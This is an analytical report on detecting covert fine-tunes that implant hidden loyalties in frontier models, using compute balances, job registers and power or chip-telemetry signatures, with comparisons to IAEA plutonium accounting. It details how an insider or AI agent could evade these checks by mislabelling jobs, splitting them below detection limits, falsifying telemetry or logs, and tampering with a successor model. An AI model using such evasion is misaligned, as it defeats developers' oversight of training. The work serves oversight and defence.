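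In one example breakdown, capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute, other R&D 4% and idle chips 7%. The idle category covers spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. On the example cluster, 7% is about 15 million GPU-hours. If the developer estimates idle time by subtracting everything else from the total, an undeclared job is counted as idle time, so the developer has to confirm separately that the chips were idle.

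Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme would not withstand deliberate cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be good enough to verify a slowdown. On the example cluster, 6% is 13 million GPU-hours, or nearly 29,000 example jobs.

Their sampling is also aimed at a different kind of lie, in which a company evades a slowdown by disguising capabilities work as something else. They suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects every two weeks, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. The example job would have about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample if an attacker labelled it as a separate safety project, and no chance if the attacker called it an ablation, because it would then count as capabilities work.

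Public reports of compute use are even coarser. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down how the company allocates its compute, but not in enough detail to show a single fine-tune. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could check individual labels if that access includes the list of jobs.

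### An honest ablation that nobody recorded

Suppose a researcher reserves an eight-GPU server for debugging, finishes early, and uses it over the weekend to test a fine-tune without one of its data sources. The test takes 56 hours, or about 450 GPU-hours. The result is uninteresting, and the researcher never writes it down.

In a strict balance, this leaves the same gap as the example job. If the auditor accepts the debugging reservation as an explanation, the gap closes, but an attacker could give the same explanation. The auditor can ask the researcher for the script, the data file and some plots, which the researcher probably still has. These don't prove what the chips did, but faking them takes effort.

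If researchers failed to record 1% of the example cluster's 97 million GPU-hours of other research, in blocks of 450, the auditor would have about 2,160 blocks to ask about each quarter. If one of them were a covert job, a randomly chosen block would have less than a 0.05% chance of being it. At an hour per block, asking about all of them would take one person about a year. A frontier developer could afford that, but an hour is only enough to hear an explanation and glance at the files.

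### A red-team exercise that implants a loyalty

Safety researchers, including Lamerton and Roger, implant loyalties to test whether auditors can detect them. If a developer does this with its own frontier model, the job can match an attacker's in code, data, size and result. The register entry for the job is truthful, so the job should pass the balance. The risk is that somebody later deploys the loyal weights.

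A well-designed auditing exercise also gives the developer a legitimate reason to keep the register vague. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, the teams did not know the model's hidden objective, and a register entry naming it would have spoiled the test. Someone outside the audit team therefore has to keep the true description of the job. If an executive is a possible attacker, the person who keeps it should not report to that executive.

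The description also needs a date. Otherwise, anyone caught with an undeclared loyalty fine-tune could claim it was an exercise. If the developer deposits a sealed description before the job starts, with the number of planned runs and a list of the people who may read the weights, the auditor can later check the job against it. The developer would have to explain any extra run separately.

### A covert job registered as an ablation

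In this case the job has an owner, a project and a plausible name, such as "fine-tuning without coding data, run 3". Its recorded GPU-hours match the hours used, so the accounting shows no unexplained compute.

An auditor can look for inconsistencies in the project. Ablations normally come in sets, with a baseline and variants that differ in one respect, and somebody compares the results. A fine-tune presented as an ablation is a little odd if it has no baseline and nobody compared its results with anything. An attacker can avoid this by running two real ablations beside the false one. The extra runs would cost about $1,800 at $2 per GPU-hour, which isn't much of a deterrent.

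Reading the training data is a stronger test, since Lamerton and Roger's small model caught at least one poisoned conversation in every sample of 100. Rating 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens from each of 216,000 jobs would mean reading about 22 billion tokens a quarter. This would cost about $22,000 at $1 per million tokens, roughly the input price of small commercial models.

False alarms would take up more time. In each of those samples, the small model also gave its worst rating to two harmless conversations. At that rate, the auditor would have to dismiss 432,000 harmless conversations each quarter. Spending a minute on each would take 7,200 hours, or about three and a half working years. Better prompts or a second, larger model could probably cut this work a great deal. The false-alarm rate on a developer's real data may also be quite different, especially since its safety teams have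 good reasons to train models on disturbing material.

An attacker who expects someone to read the training data may dilute it with harmless examples, but diluting it to about 3% would increase the example job to some 8,500 GPU-hours, which is harder to justify. The attacker could also register a harmless data file and train on another. Re-execution can catch this, because rerunning the job on the registered data would produce different weights. But if the attacker registers the real data under a false purpose, the rerun would match. An auditor therefore needs to rerun the job to establish what went into it and have someone read the data to judge whether it fits the stated purpose.

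### What fuller records would cost

Most of the fields that Dean and Larsen list are easy to collect. The scheduler already records the owner, the chips and the times, and the program that launches a job can save the version of the code and a fingerprint of each data file. Even at 10 kilobytes per job, a million jobs would produce only 10 gigabytes of records.

Saving the trained weights takes more space. A checkpoint of a trillion weights at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, so the final checkpoints of 10,000 research jobs would take 20 petabytes. At about $20 per terabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, this would cost $400,000 a month, compared with about $144 million a month for the example cluster's GPU-hours at $2 each. For LoRA jobs, the developer could store much less by keeping only the added matrices.

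The main burden of labeling jobs is the time it takes people. Someone has to say what each job is for, and exploratory researchers often don't know yet. They change the code halfway through, or abandon a run after ten minutes and start another because the first gave them an idea. If 1,000 researchers each started 20 jobs a day and took a minute to describe each one, they would use about 330 hours a day, or 4% of their working time. Many would soon enter "test" for everything, so the developer would have more records but the labels would be worse.

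The number of jobs is also growing. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Agents could write their own job descriptions, which would take hardly any human time. But an agent tampering with its successor would write its own description too, so the developer should take the facts about the job from the launching program and treat the agent's stated purpose as a claim to check.

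Exempting small jobs would reduce the burden, but a threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours would also exempt the example job. A better exemption would cover jobs that never read the weights of a model the developer might release. Researchers could then test ideas on small or openly available models with almost no paperwork. They would have to state a purpose and accept a data check only when they used the developer's frontier weights. An attacker could still run trials under the exemption, but the final fine-tune has to start from those weights, so it would not be exempt.

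## The smallest undeclared job a compute balance can detect

Even if every honest job on the example cluster had a truthful entry in the register, the balance would not be exactly zero. The auditor's figures for total and declared use both contain errors, so the remainder would vary around zero from quarter to quarter. An attacker's undeclared job adds to the remainder, and the detection limit is the smallest such job that an auditor can reliably distinguish from this variation.

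### How the limit follows from the error

If an auditor balanced the same honest cluster thousands of times, most of the remainders would be close to zero and a few would be far from it, so a chart of them would be bell-shaped. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures the width of the bell. About two-thirds of the results lie within one standard deviation of the centre, and about 95% within two.

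The auditor sees only one of these remainders and has to decide whether it is large enough to investigate. Statisticians call this a hypothesis test. The auditor starts by assuming that nothing is hidden, and gives up that assumption only if an honest cluster would rarely produce such a large remainder. Suppose σ is 100 GPU-hours:

1. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. If the auditor investigates every remainder above 164.5 GPU-hours, an honest developer will face an unnecessary investigation in one balance out of 20.
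2. Now somebody runs an undeclared job of exactly 164.5 GPU-hours. This moves the whole bell up by 164.5, so its centre sits on the alarm level. Half of the possible results are still below that level, and the auditor misses the job half the time.
3. To miss only 5% of such jobs, the auditor needs the centre of the bell to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The job then has to be 329 GPU-hours.

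The general rule is

detection limit = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ ≈ 3.3 × σ

The two 5% figures are a choice, and an auditor who wants only 1% false alarms needs a multiplier of about 4. Smaller jobs can also be detected. A job of one standard deviation sets off the alarm 26% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no job.

### One balance for the whole cluster

The example cluster has 216 million GPU-hours in a quarter, so a 1% error gives a standard deviation of 2.16 million GPU-hours. A good rack meter achieves about 1%, but that is optimistic for an auditor, who also has to convert energy into work. The auditor would investigate any remainder above 3.6 million GPU-hours. The detection limit is about 7.1 million GPU-hours, nearly 16,000 times the example job.

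At the chip speed assumed for the example job, 7.1 million GPU-hours is about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This balance would therefore probably reveal an undeclared run at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the kind of violation compute accounting was meant to catch. But the example job would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 5.002%, and running it 1,000 times would raise the chance to only about 7.5%.

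Better instruments would not bring the detection limit down to the size of the example job. With an error of 0.2%, the accuracy class of the best revenue-grade meters, the limit is still 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about 3,200 example jobs. To detect one example job in a single balance, the auditor would need a standard deviation of 137 GPU-hours, which is 0.00006% of the total.

Most realistic errors are larger than 1%. With a 10% error, the limit is 71 million GPU-hours, a third of the cluster's capacity. If the auditor knows only that the chips' MFU was between 20% and 60%, with every value equally likely, the standard deviation is about 29% of the estimate, and the limit rises to roughly 95% of the cluster's capacity.

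### What nuclear inspectors do about the same problem

Nuclear inspectors have worked with balances like this for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, which passes through the plant as liquids and powders. Inspectors want to know whether any has gone missing. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) calls the discrepancy "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

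MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

In facilities that handle only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other value as a sign of a problem. In plants that process material in bulk, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF because every measurement has an error.

The compute balance can be of either kind. GPU-hours from a trustworthy scheduler log can be counted like fuel assemblies. If the auditor also has independent confirmation of which chips were idle, they can establish that 450 GPU-hours are missing without statistics. The 1% error matters when the auditor can't trust the log and has to infer the chips' work from meters or from assumptions about efficiency. Since an executive or an AI agent may be able to edit the log, an auditor who suspects either of them has the same problem as the inspector at the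 bulk plant.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. An expert advisory group recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate below 5%. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group proposed these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

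Large plants could not meet them. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1% when an operator closes the balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant. Lyman (2005) explains in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the agency used to calculate the smallest loss it could expect to detect as 3.29 × relative error × throughput, the formula derived above. He cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for a large Japanese plant at Rokkasho. With one inventory a year, the limit was 246 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 30 bombs.

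When the measurement error exceeded the amount it was looking for, the IAEA adopted a weaker goal based on what measurements at a given plant could detect, and later dropped that goal too. Some people saw the change as a move towards stricter standards, but Lyman thinks it could also have been a way to hide how poor the measurements were.

Inspectors also came to rely more on seals and cameras, which can show that a tank has stayed closed, so nobody has to measure its contents. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) consider these useful but no substitute for better accounts, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch. In some countries the IAEA also relaxed its inspections of declared plants, reasoning that it could detect the secret facility a state would need to process diverted material. Kuperman and colleagues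 doubt that it can find every such facility.

The remaining option is to take the plant apart. Lyman describes a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an error of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes where the work took place, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on the clean-up and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms, which could still have been more than one significant quantity.

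Accounting sometimes reveals losses that other systems miss. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The safety instruments failed to reveal the leak, and the first sign was a discrepancy that accounting staff noticed in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. According to the company's review, the accounting system was meant to give overall balances and could not track material as it moved through the plant.

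### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference from nuclear material accounting is that a hidden loyalty has no significant quantity. A thief can't make a bomb from 80 grams of plutonium, so inspectors can judge their methods against a fixed amount. Estimates of the compute needed to implant a narrow loyalty in a frontier model run from about 18 to 16,000 GPU-hours, and an attacker who learns the auditor's detection limit can try to get below it with less data or more efficient software. An auditor therefore can't promise that a job below the limit is harmless.

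Used GPU-hours also can't be measured again, unlike plutonium. Plutonium persists, so inspectors who doubt a balance can re-measure the plant's inventory months later. An auditor can re-execute the declared jobs to see how much compute they need, but can't find out what else the chips did unless somebody recorded it at the time. The IAEA aims to detect a theft of separated plutonium within a month, partly because turning it into bomb parts takes a week or more. An attacker could deploy a model with a hidden loyalty within hours of finishing the fine-tune.

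Miller showed that weekly inventories would reveal the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that an inventory of a large plant itself takes about a week, since workers have to clean out the equipment first. A cluster's meters and logs run all the time, so a compute auditor can close the balance every week or every day without stopping any work.

### Closing the balance over smaller blocks

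Under the agreements that govern IAEA inspections, the size of an accounting area should depend on how accurately inspectors can balance it. An auditor can likewise divide a cluster into blocks, each a group of chips over a few days, and calculate a separate remainder for each. A 1% error on a small block is a small number of GPU-hours, while the attacker's job stays the same size. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to nuclear balances, illustrates the principle with pairs of bell curves, where the same loss is much easier to see when the curves are narrow.

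The largest block in which the auditor can detect the example job follows from the formula:

block size = 450 ÷ (3.29 × 0.01) ≈ 13,700 GPU-hours

This is roughly 72 GPUs, or nine eight-chip servers, for eight days. The ten-chip weekend job fits easily inside one block, and an auditor who checked only that block would have a 95% chance of noticing it.

The auditor doesn't know which block to check. The example cluster has about 15,800 blocks each quarter, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 790 false alarms, or 12 every working day. If one covert job runs in the cluster, the chance that any particular alarm comes from it is about one in 800.

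Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore them or even switch off the equipment, which makes detection less likely than before. Lyman is less worried, arguing that since the attacks of September 2001 most people accept occasional false alarms at airports as the price of security. The airport comparison seems to understate the auditor's burden, since searching a bag takes minutes and explaining a block of GPU-hours could take an hour. Still, a frontier developer could easily afford the one or two people needed for 790 hours of work a quarter, but it would be harder to keep them suspicious after several hundred innocent explanations.

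Alternatively, the auditor can limit the expected number of false alarms to one a quarter by raising the alarm level from 1.645 to nearly 4 standard deviations. The job must then be about 5.6 standard deviations in size for a 95% chance of detection, so the blocks have to shrink to about 8,000 GPU-hours, or 42 GPUs for eight days. There are about 27,000 of these blocks in a quarter.

This calculation assumes that the bell curve is accurate for events that happen only once in 27,000 times. Real clusters have crashed jobs, mistyped entries and faulty sensors, which produce large errors more often than a bell curve predicts. The true number of false alarms would probably be much higher than one.

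Honest omissions also cause alarms, and statistics can't remove those alarms. If researchers failed to record 1% of their work, the auditor would detect nearly all of the 2,000 or so gaps at either alarm level and would have to ask about each one. Small blocks are therefore not much use without good records of small jobs.

Smaller blocks also need more instruments. Baker and colleagues note that a few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but measuring individual chips precisely may mean redesigning the servers to fit a device between each chip and its power supply. For blocks of nine servers, one meter per server is enough, but the example cluster would need 12,500 meters.

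The error may also be larger than 1%. With detailed knowledge of a job, researchers have predicted its energy use to within about 3% to 7%, but their predictions were much worse without that knowledge. At a 5% error, a block can hold only 2,700 GPU-hours, and the auditor gets nearly 4,000 false alarms a quarter. At 10%, a block is one eight-chip server for about a week, and there are 7,900 false alarms a quarter. The example job then takes up a third of its block, and it would be more sensible to ask directly what that server was doing.

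### Splitting the job, and why some errors cancel

An attacker who knows about the blocks can divide the work among them. The IAEA calls the equivalent theft of nuclear material "protracted diversion", which means taking a little at a time until it adds up to a significant quantity. If the attacker runs the fine-tune as 90 pieces of five GPU-hours, each in a different block, the chance of an alarm in each of those blocks rises from 5% to about 5.4%, which nobody would notice.

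Inspectors look for protracted diversion by adding up the MUF over several periods, and the auditor can similarly add up the remainders of all the blocks. Whether this works depends on how the errors in different blocks are related.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. If two blocks each have a standard deviation of 137 GPU-hours, the standard deviation of their sum is 137 × √2, or about 193, instead of 274. For all 15,800 blocks, it is 137 × √15,800, or about 17,200 GPU-hours, which is 0.008% of the cluster's GPU-hours for the quarter. The detection limit for the whole quarter would then be about 57,000 GPU-hours, or 126 example jobs, which is one-125th of the 7.1 million limit.

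A shared bias, such as a wrong figure for the chips' peak speed, does not cancel. A 1% bias shifts the total by 2.16 million GPU-hours however many blocks the auditor uses. Even if the shared error has a standard deviation of only 0.1%, the detection limit for the whole cluster is about 710,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 1,600 example jobs, and independent errors add little to it.

Blocks help with a shared bias in another way. If every block appears to have 1% too much compute, the auditor can subtract the typical remainder and look for blocks that still stand out. This works best when the blocks do similar work, such as servers in one pre-training run. It works less well when a cluster mixes many kinds of research, since each kind may have its own bias. An insider would probably choose a mixed cluster, because a small fine-tune is less conspicuous there. The subtraction would also hide a covert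 job spread evenly over the cluster.

Comparing blocks can reveal a small job concentrated in one place, and adding the blocks up can reveal a large enough job however it is spread across them. Neither check detects the example job when it is cut into 90 pieces.

### How large a project has to be

Some attackers need more compute than the example job uses. The table repeats the calculation for larger amounts, assuming a 1% independent error in each block, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate.

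| Size compared with the example job | GPU-hours | Largest usable block (GPU-hours) | Blocks per quarter | False alarms per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 13,700 | 15,800 | 790 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 137,000 | 1,580 | 79 |
| 100 | 45,000 | 1.37 million | 158 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 450,000 | 13.7 million | 16 | Fewer than 1 |

A single balance of the whole cluster with a 1% shared error would miss all four, because even the largest is only a sixteenth of the detection limit.

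With separate blocks, accounting begins to help when the undeclared job is about ten times the size of the example job. That is roughly the estimated 5,000 GPU-hours for a whole loyalty project, including trials and tests against audits. To detect a job that large, a block can cover about 800 GPUs for a week, and the auditor gets about one false alarm per working day. Larger blocks also tolerate honest mistakes better. A weekend test that someone forgot to declare is a third of a standard deviation in a block of 137,000 GPU-hours, but in the smallest blocks it looks exactly like the attack.

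At 100 times the example job, the check is manageable, with about eight false alarms a quarter, or about 40 if the error is really 5% instead of 1%. A broad loyalty might need a job this large if Kwon is right that broad loyalties take far more data, though nobody knows. A job 1,000 times the size of the example would show up in a balance of the entire cluster closed every five or six days, as long as shared errors stay small.

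These figures assume that the attacker does all the work in one block, which is unlikely because the project involves trials, audits and a final run. Eight trials run in different weeks are eight jobs of 450 GPU-hours each, and a careful attacker would run most of them outside the developer's machines. Accounting is therefore most likely to catch attackers who are hurried, inexperienced or confined to the developer's machines, as an AI agent might be.

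### Jobs that no precision would reveal

All of these limits concern undeclared jobs. A mislabelled job, such as a loyalty fine-tune registered as a 450-hour ablation, adds nothing to the remainder, so better instruments would not help the auditor detect it.

The IAEA distinguishes two ways to hide a theft of nuclear material. In "diversion into MUF", the thief lets the books show the loss and hopes that inspectors will blame measurement error. An undeclared fine-tune is hidden the same way. In "diversion into D", the books still list the stolen material as present, and inspectors can detect the theft only by measuring the containers. The closest equivalent in compute accounting is a register that overstates the GPU-hours of an honest run to make room for a covert one. Re-executing part of the honest run would show that it needed less compute than the register claims.

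A mislabelled job is harder to catch than either of these because its declared amount of compute is correct. Inspectors can discover that plutonium is missing by re-measuring its container, but the same check on the job falsely labelled an ablation would confirm that it used 450 GPU-hours.

Attackers can also exploit entries that nobody checks. The IAEA uses the name "MUF tuners" for items such as discarded waste, which an operator can adjust to give the MUF any value. Crashed jobs, repairs and idle chips could be misused in the same way in a compute balance. An insider can keep a server's weekend hours out of the total by logging it as broken, unless a power meter shows that it was busy.

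Compute accounting can't detect poisoned data inside a declared run, because a chip does the same arithmetic on a poisoned conversation as on a harmless one of the same length. The meter readings would therefore match those of a clean run with the same number of tokens. If the poisoned text makes the run slightly longer, the register correctly records the longer run.

### What to do when the balance is ambiguous

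Most alarms won't lead to a clear answer, so an auditor needs a procedure for unresolved cases. Baker and colleagues list several responses in order of severity, and these responses work differently for a small fine-tune than for a treaty violation.

Studies of arms control found it helpful to have a permanent commission where experts from both sides can settle misunderstandings promptly. Inside a company, the equivalent could be a few engineers with access to the scheduler logs who answer auditors' questions every day. They should not report to anyone the auditors might suspect.

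**Focused investigation.** The auditor can apply the usual methods more intensively to the suspicious area, for example by sampling more chips or re-executing more of its declared jobs. Baker and colleagues note that this also takes up the developer's time, which gives it a reason to keep careful records. Re-executing every declared job for one block of 72 GPUs would cost roughly $27,000 in chip time at $2 an hour. Doing that for all 790 false alarms would cost about $22 million a quarter, so the auditor would have to choose a few to investigate this way.

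A compliance test might normally report only yes or no, to protect the developer's secrets. If doubts remain, the two sides could agree on more revealing tests. They could also let more people inspect the declarations directly, starting with employees who already know the work and ending, if necessary, with the auditor reading the code.

In extreme cases, the auditor could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation as a precaution. This would stop a long secret training run but do little against the example job, which finishes in a weekend, several days before an eight-day block closes. Stopping the whole example cluster would also waste about $4.8 million of chip time a day. A better response would be to keep the chips running and delay the release of any weights that the suspicious machines could have produced.

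Baker and colleagues suggest penalising ambiguous findings partially, or only some of the time, so that nobody can build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones. Penalising a single alarm with a 5% false alarm rate would punish many honest teams. A record of past alarms is more informative, because an honest team has only a one in 8,000 chance of setting off alarms in all of three given blocks if the errors are independent. An auditor could therefore reserve the expensive checks for accounts with repeated alarms, though this might miss an attacker who needs only one weekend.

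## Recognising a training job by its power draw and telemetry

An auditor using a compute balance checks for missing compute, and 450 GPU-hours is a tiny amount in a large cluster. The auditor can instead check what kind of work each chip is doing. The example job fully occupies its chips, so if training draws power in a distinctive pattern, those chips will show it however large the rest of the cluster is. Such a pattern is called a workload signature, and Baker and colleagues' Option C depends on having one for each declared job.

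Four studies published between June and November 2026 tested how reliably signatures distinguish training from other work. Some used outside meters, and one used telemetry, meaning the readings a chip reports about itself, such as temperature and memory use.

### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same step thousands of times. In each step, the chips do the forward and backward passes for a batch of text and then update the weights. When many chips train one model, each usually handles part of the batch, so they must combine their corrections to the weights before updating them. The chips draw more power while they calculate than while they wait for one another. Because they work in lockstep, their power rises and falls together, and a meter on the whole group shows a regular wave.

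Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled these waves in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study their effect on electricity grids. In their model, a large training run completes a cycle about once a second, calculating for 55% to 80% of the cycle and drawing about 30% less power for the rest. Fine-tuning in the model has a slower cycle of roughly 1.4 to 3.3 seconds and a deeper drop of about 80%. Other estimates of the drop are higher even for large training runs. *EasyRider* (2026) gives 80% to 95% for big clusters of modern chips.

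The published measurements closest to the example job are in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), which used LoRA to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 8, 16, 32 and 64 H100 GPUs and recorded the power ten times a second. After about three minutes of start-up, the power rose and fell with the training steps at every GPU count, and the swings became more pronounced with more GPUs. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which measured 1,788 fine-tuning runs, also found a regular dip whenever the software saved a checkpoint.

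A model answering prompts does no backward passes or weight updates. It processes each prompt in a short burst of arithmetic, then generates the answer one token at a time, which takes less power because the chip spends more of its time fetching data from memory. A busy server handles many prompts at once and starts new ones as others finish, so the bursts overlap and usually produce no steady rhythm.

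Wang and colleagues found that inference can also make power rise and fall in regular cycles. When a server always had the same number of requests in progress, the requests tended to start and finish together. Bulk evaluations could plausibly produce the same pattern. A steady rhythm is therefore evidence of synchronised, repetitive work, which is usually but not always training.

### Measuring a whole site

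Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the training rhythm in the power supply of an entire data centre. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated one, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own for inference. In each five-minute simulation, one large workload accounts for 90% of the peak power, four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tunes share the other 5%. The detector has to classify the large workload as training or inference.

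The speed of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or parts of the network slow down. The detector therefore cuts each recording into overlapping 16-second frames and finds the strongest rhythm that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught every training run when the drift was moderate and 96% when it was largest. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs without drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

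The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing meters are far too slow. A 1% false-alarm rate on five-minute windows means about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into one test for the whole day. That test raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated honest days.

This detector would miss the example job by design. The simulated site runs its four fine-tunes whether or not the large workload is training, and the researchers set the alarm level so these background jobs would not trigger it. Each one accounts for about 1.25% of the site's peak power, and the example job is much smaller.

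On most current GPUs, the example job would also need more than the ten chips over a weekend described earlier, because the model's weights take up about 2 terabytes and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. On 64 chips, the same 450 GPU-hours take about seven hours. Those 64 chips draw about 0.06% of the power of a 100,000-GPU cluster, or a twentieth of what one background fine-tune draws in the simulation. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a power swing of 667 watts per H100, measured from the grid. The site's power would therefore swing by 67 megawatts if all 100,000 chips trained one model, but by only 43 kilowatts for the example job.

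Moving the meter closer to the chips solves the problem of size. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 GPUs, where each group of 72 shares a pair of racks. A 64-chip job would occupy 89% of such a group, almost the same share as the large workload in the simulation. The example cluster would need about 1,400 meters, one for each group. If every group ran only inference and had the simulated false-alarm rate, the auditor would get about two false alarms a day. Meta's existing system would need an upgrade, since it polls even critical equipment at most once every three seconds.

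The example job's cycle may also be too long for the detector, which searches for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. If each of the 64 chips processed one 1,000-token conversation per step, a step would take about 20 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues note that an auditor can search for longer cycles by using longer frames. The job would repeat its cycle about 1,270 times in seven hours, so there would be plenty of repetitions to find, but nobody has tested the detector on cycles that long.

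### Measuring individual chips

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, sampled once a second. The dataset has 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, in machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

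They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each 30-second window as training or something else. It labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. The training data included 42 LoRA runs and models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the method also worked on types of GPU that they had left out of the fitting.

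Because the program classifies each chip separately, a larger cluster doesn't make a job harder to find. The example job consists of 54,000 chip-windows of 30 seconds each, and at the published rate the program would flag more than 53,000 of them.

Software on the server reads the telemetry, so whoever controls that software can alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this can't happen. The assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a researcher with an ordinary account, but much less safe if the attacker is an executive or an AI agent that helps run the cluster.

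A sensor outside the chip can measure power draw without relying on the chip's own software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been fitted to. The most distinctive part of a training step was the weight update, which draws less power than the rest because memory speed limits it. LoRA updates far fewer numbers, so its weight update is shorter and less visible in the recording.

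*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor and GPU but a different method. The operator first declares what the chip will do, and the auditor records the chip doing it. Kimpson fitted a program only to recordings of a small model reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The program then flagged any five-second window that didn't resemble those recordings, so it needed no examples of training.

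Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. On the test day it also detected all 188 scored episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and answered prompts for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to six an hour. Deliberate disguise lowers the detection rate, to below half in some of these studies' tests. Kimpson's check held up against the disguises it faced, but nobody had tuned them to beat it.

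Alarms from the two chip-level methods also mean different things. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's labels a window as training, while Kimpson's check labels it as undeclared. The check almost continuously flagged scientific calculations unrelated to AI, which was correct because nobody had declared them. It also flagged runs that carried out every training step but discarded the updates, so an alarm from it doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

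### Chips reserved for inference

These methods help most where a developer has set chips aside to serve customers and declared that they do nothing else. Any training on those chips is then a violation, whatever its size or purpose, and an auditor can investigate it without knowing anything about loyalties. If the example cluster splits its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, about 50,000 of its chips would be in this category.

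False alarms are still a problem at that scale, because one per chip every 8.8 hours would come to about 5,700 an hour across 50,000 chips. An auditor can remove most of them by ignoring short alarms on single chips, since the example job would keep 64 chips in alarm for seven hours. That only works if the false alarms are scattered, and a type of customer workload that nobody had recorded would also set off many chips at once and keep them in alarm.

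Unrecorded work is likely, because developers serve many models and keep updating them. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Recordings also become outdated quickly. With a reference made from a few minutes of one session, the monitor flagged 11% of the rest of that session, but 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson recommends recording every declared workload over several sessions, under supervision. The auditor should also occasionally run some known training to check that the monitor still responds, since a lack of alarms can also mean that the monitor is faulty.

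Classifiers fitted elsewhere can also mistake ordinary inference for training. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of theirs, and Kimpson ran both on recordings from the same model of GPU. Of the windows in which the chip was reading prompts, one version labelled 2.4% as training and the other labelled all of them. An auditor would have to test any such classifier on the developer's own inference before relying on it.

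An attacker who can choose where to run a job would avoid these chips. Monitoring them is still worthwhile, since an intruder or an AI agent may have access only to the inference servers. Monitoring also pushes other attackers towards the research cluster, where training leaves more records.

### Research clusters, where training is routine

On a research cluster, an auditor learns very little when a detector correctly labels the example job as training, because developers run fine-tunes there every day and the register may already list the covert job as an ablation. A loyalty fine-tune should have the same signature as an honest one with the same model, code and number of tokens, just as poisoned data leaves a declared run's meter readings unchanged.

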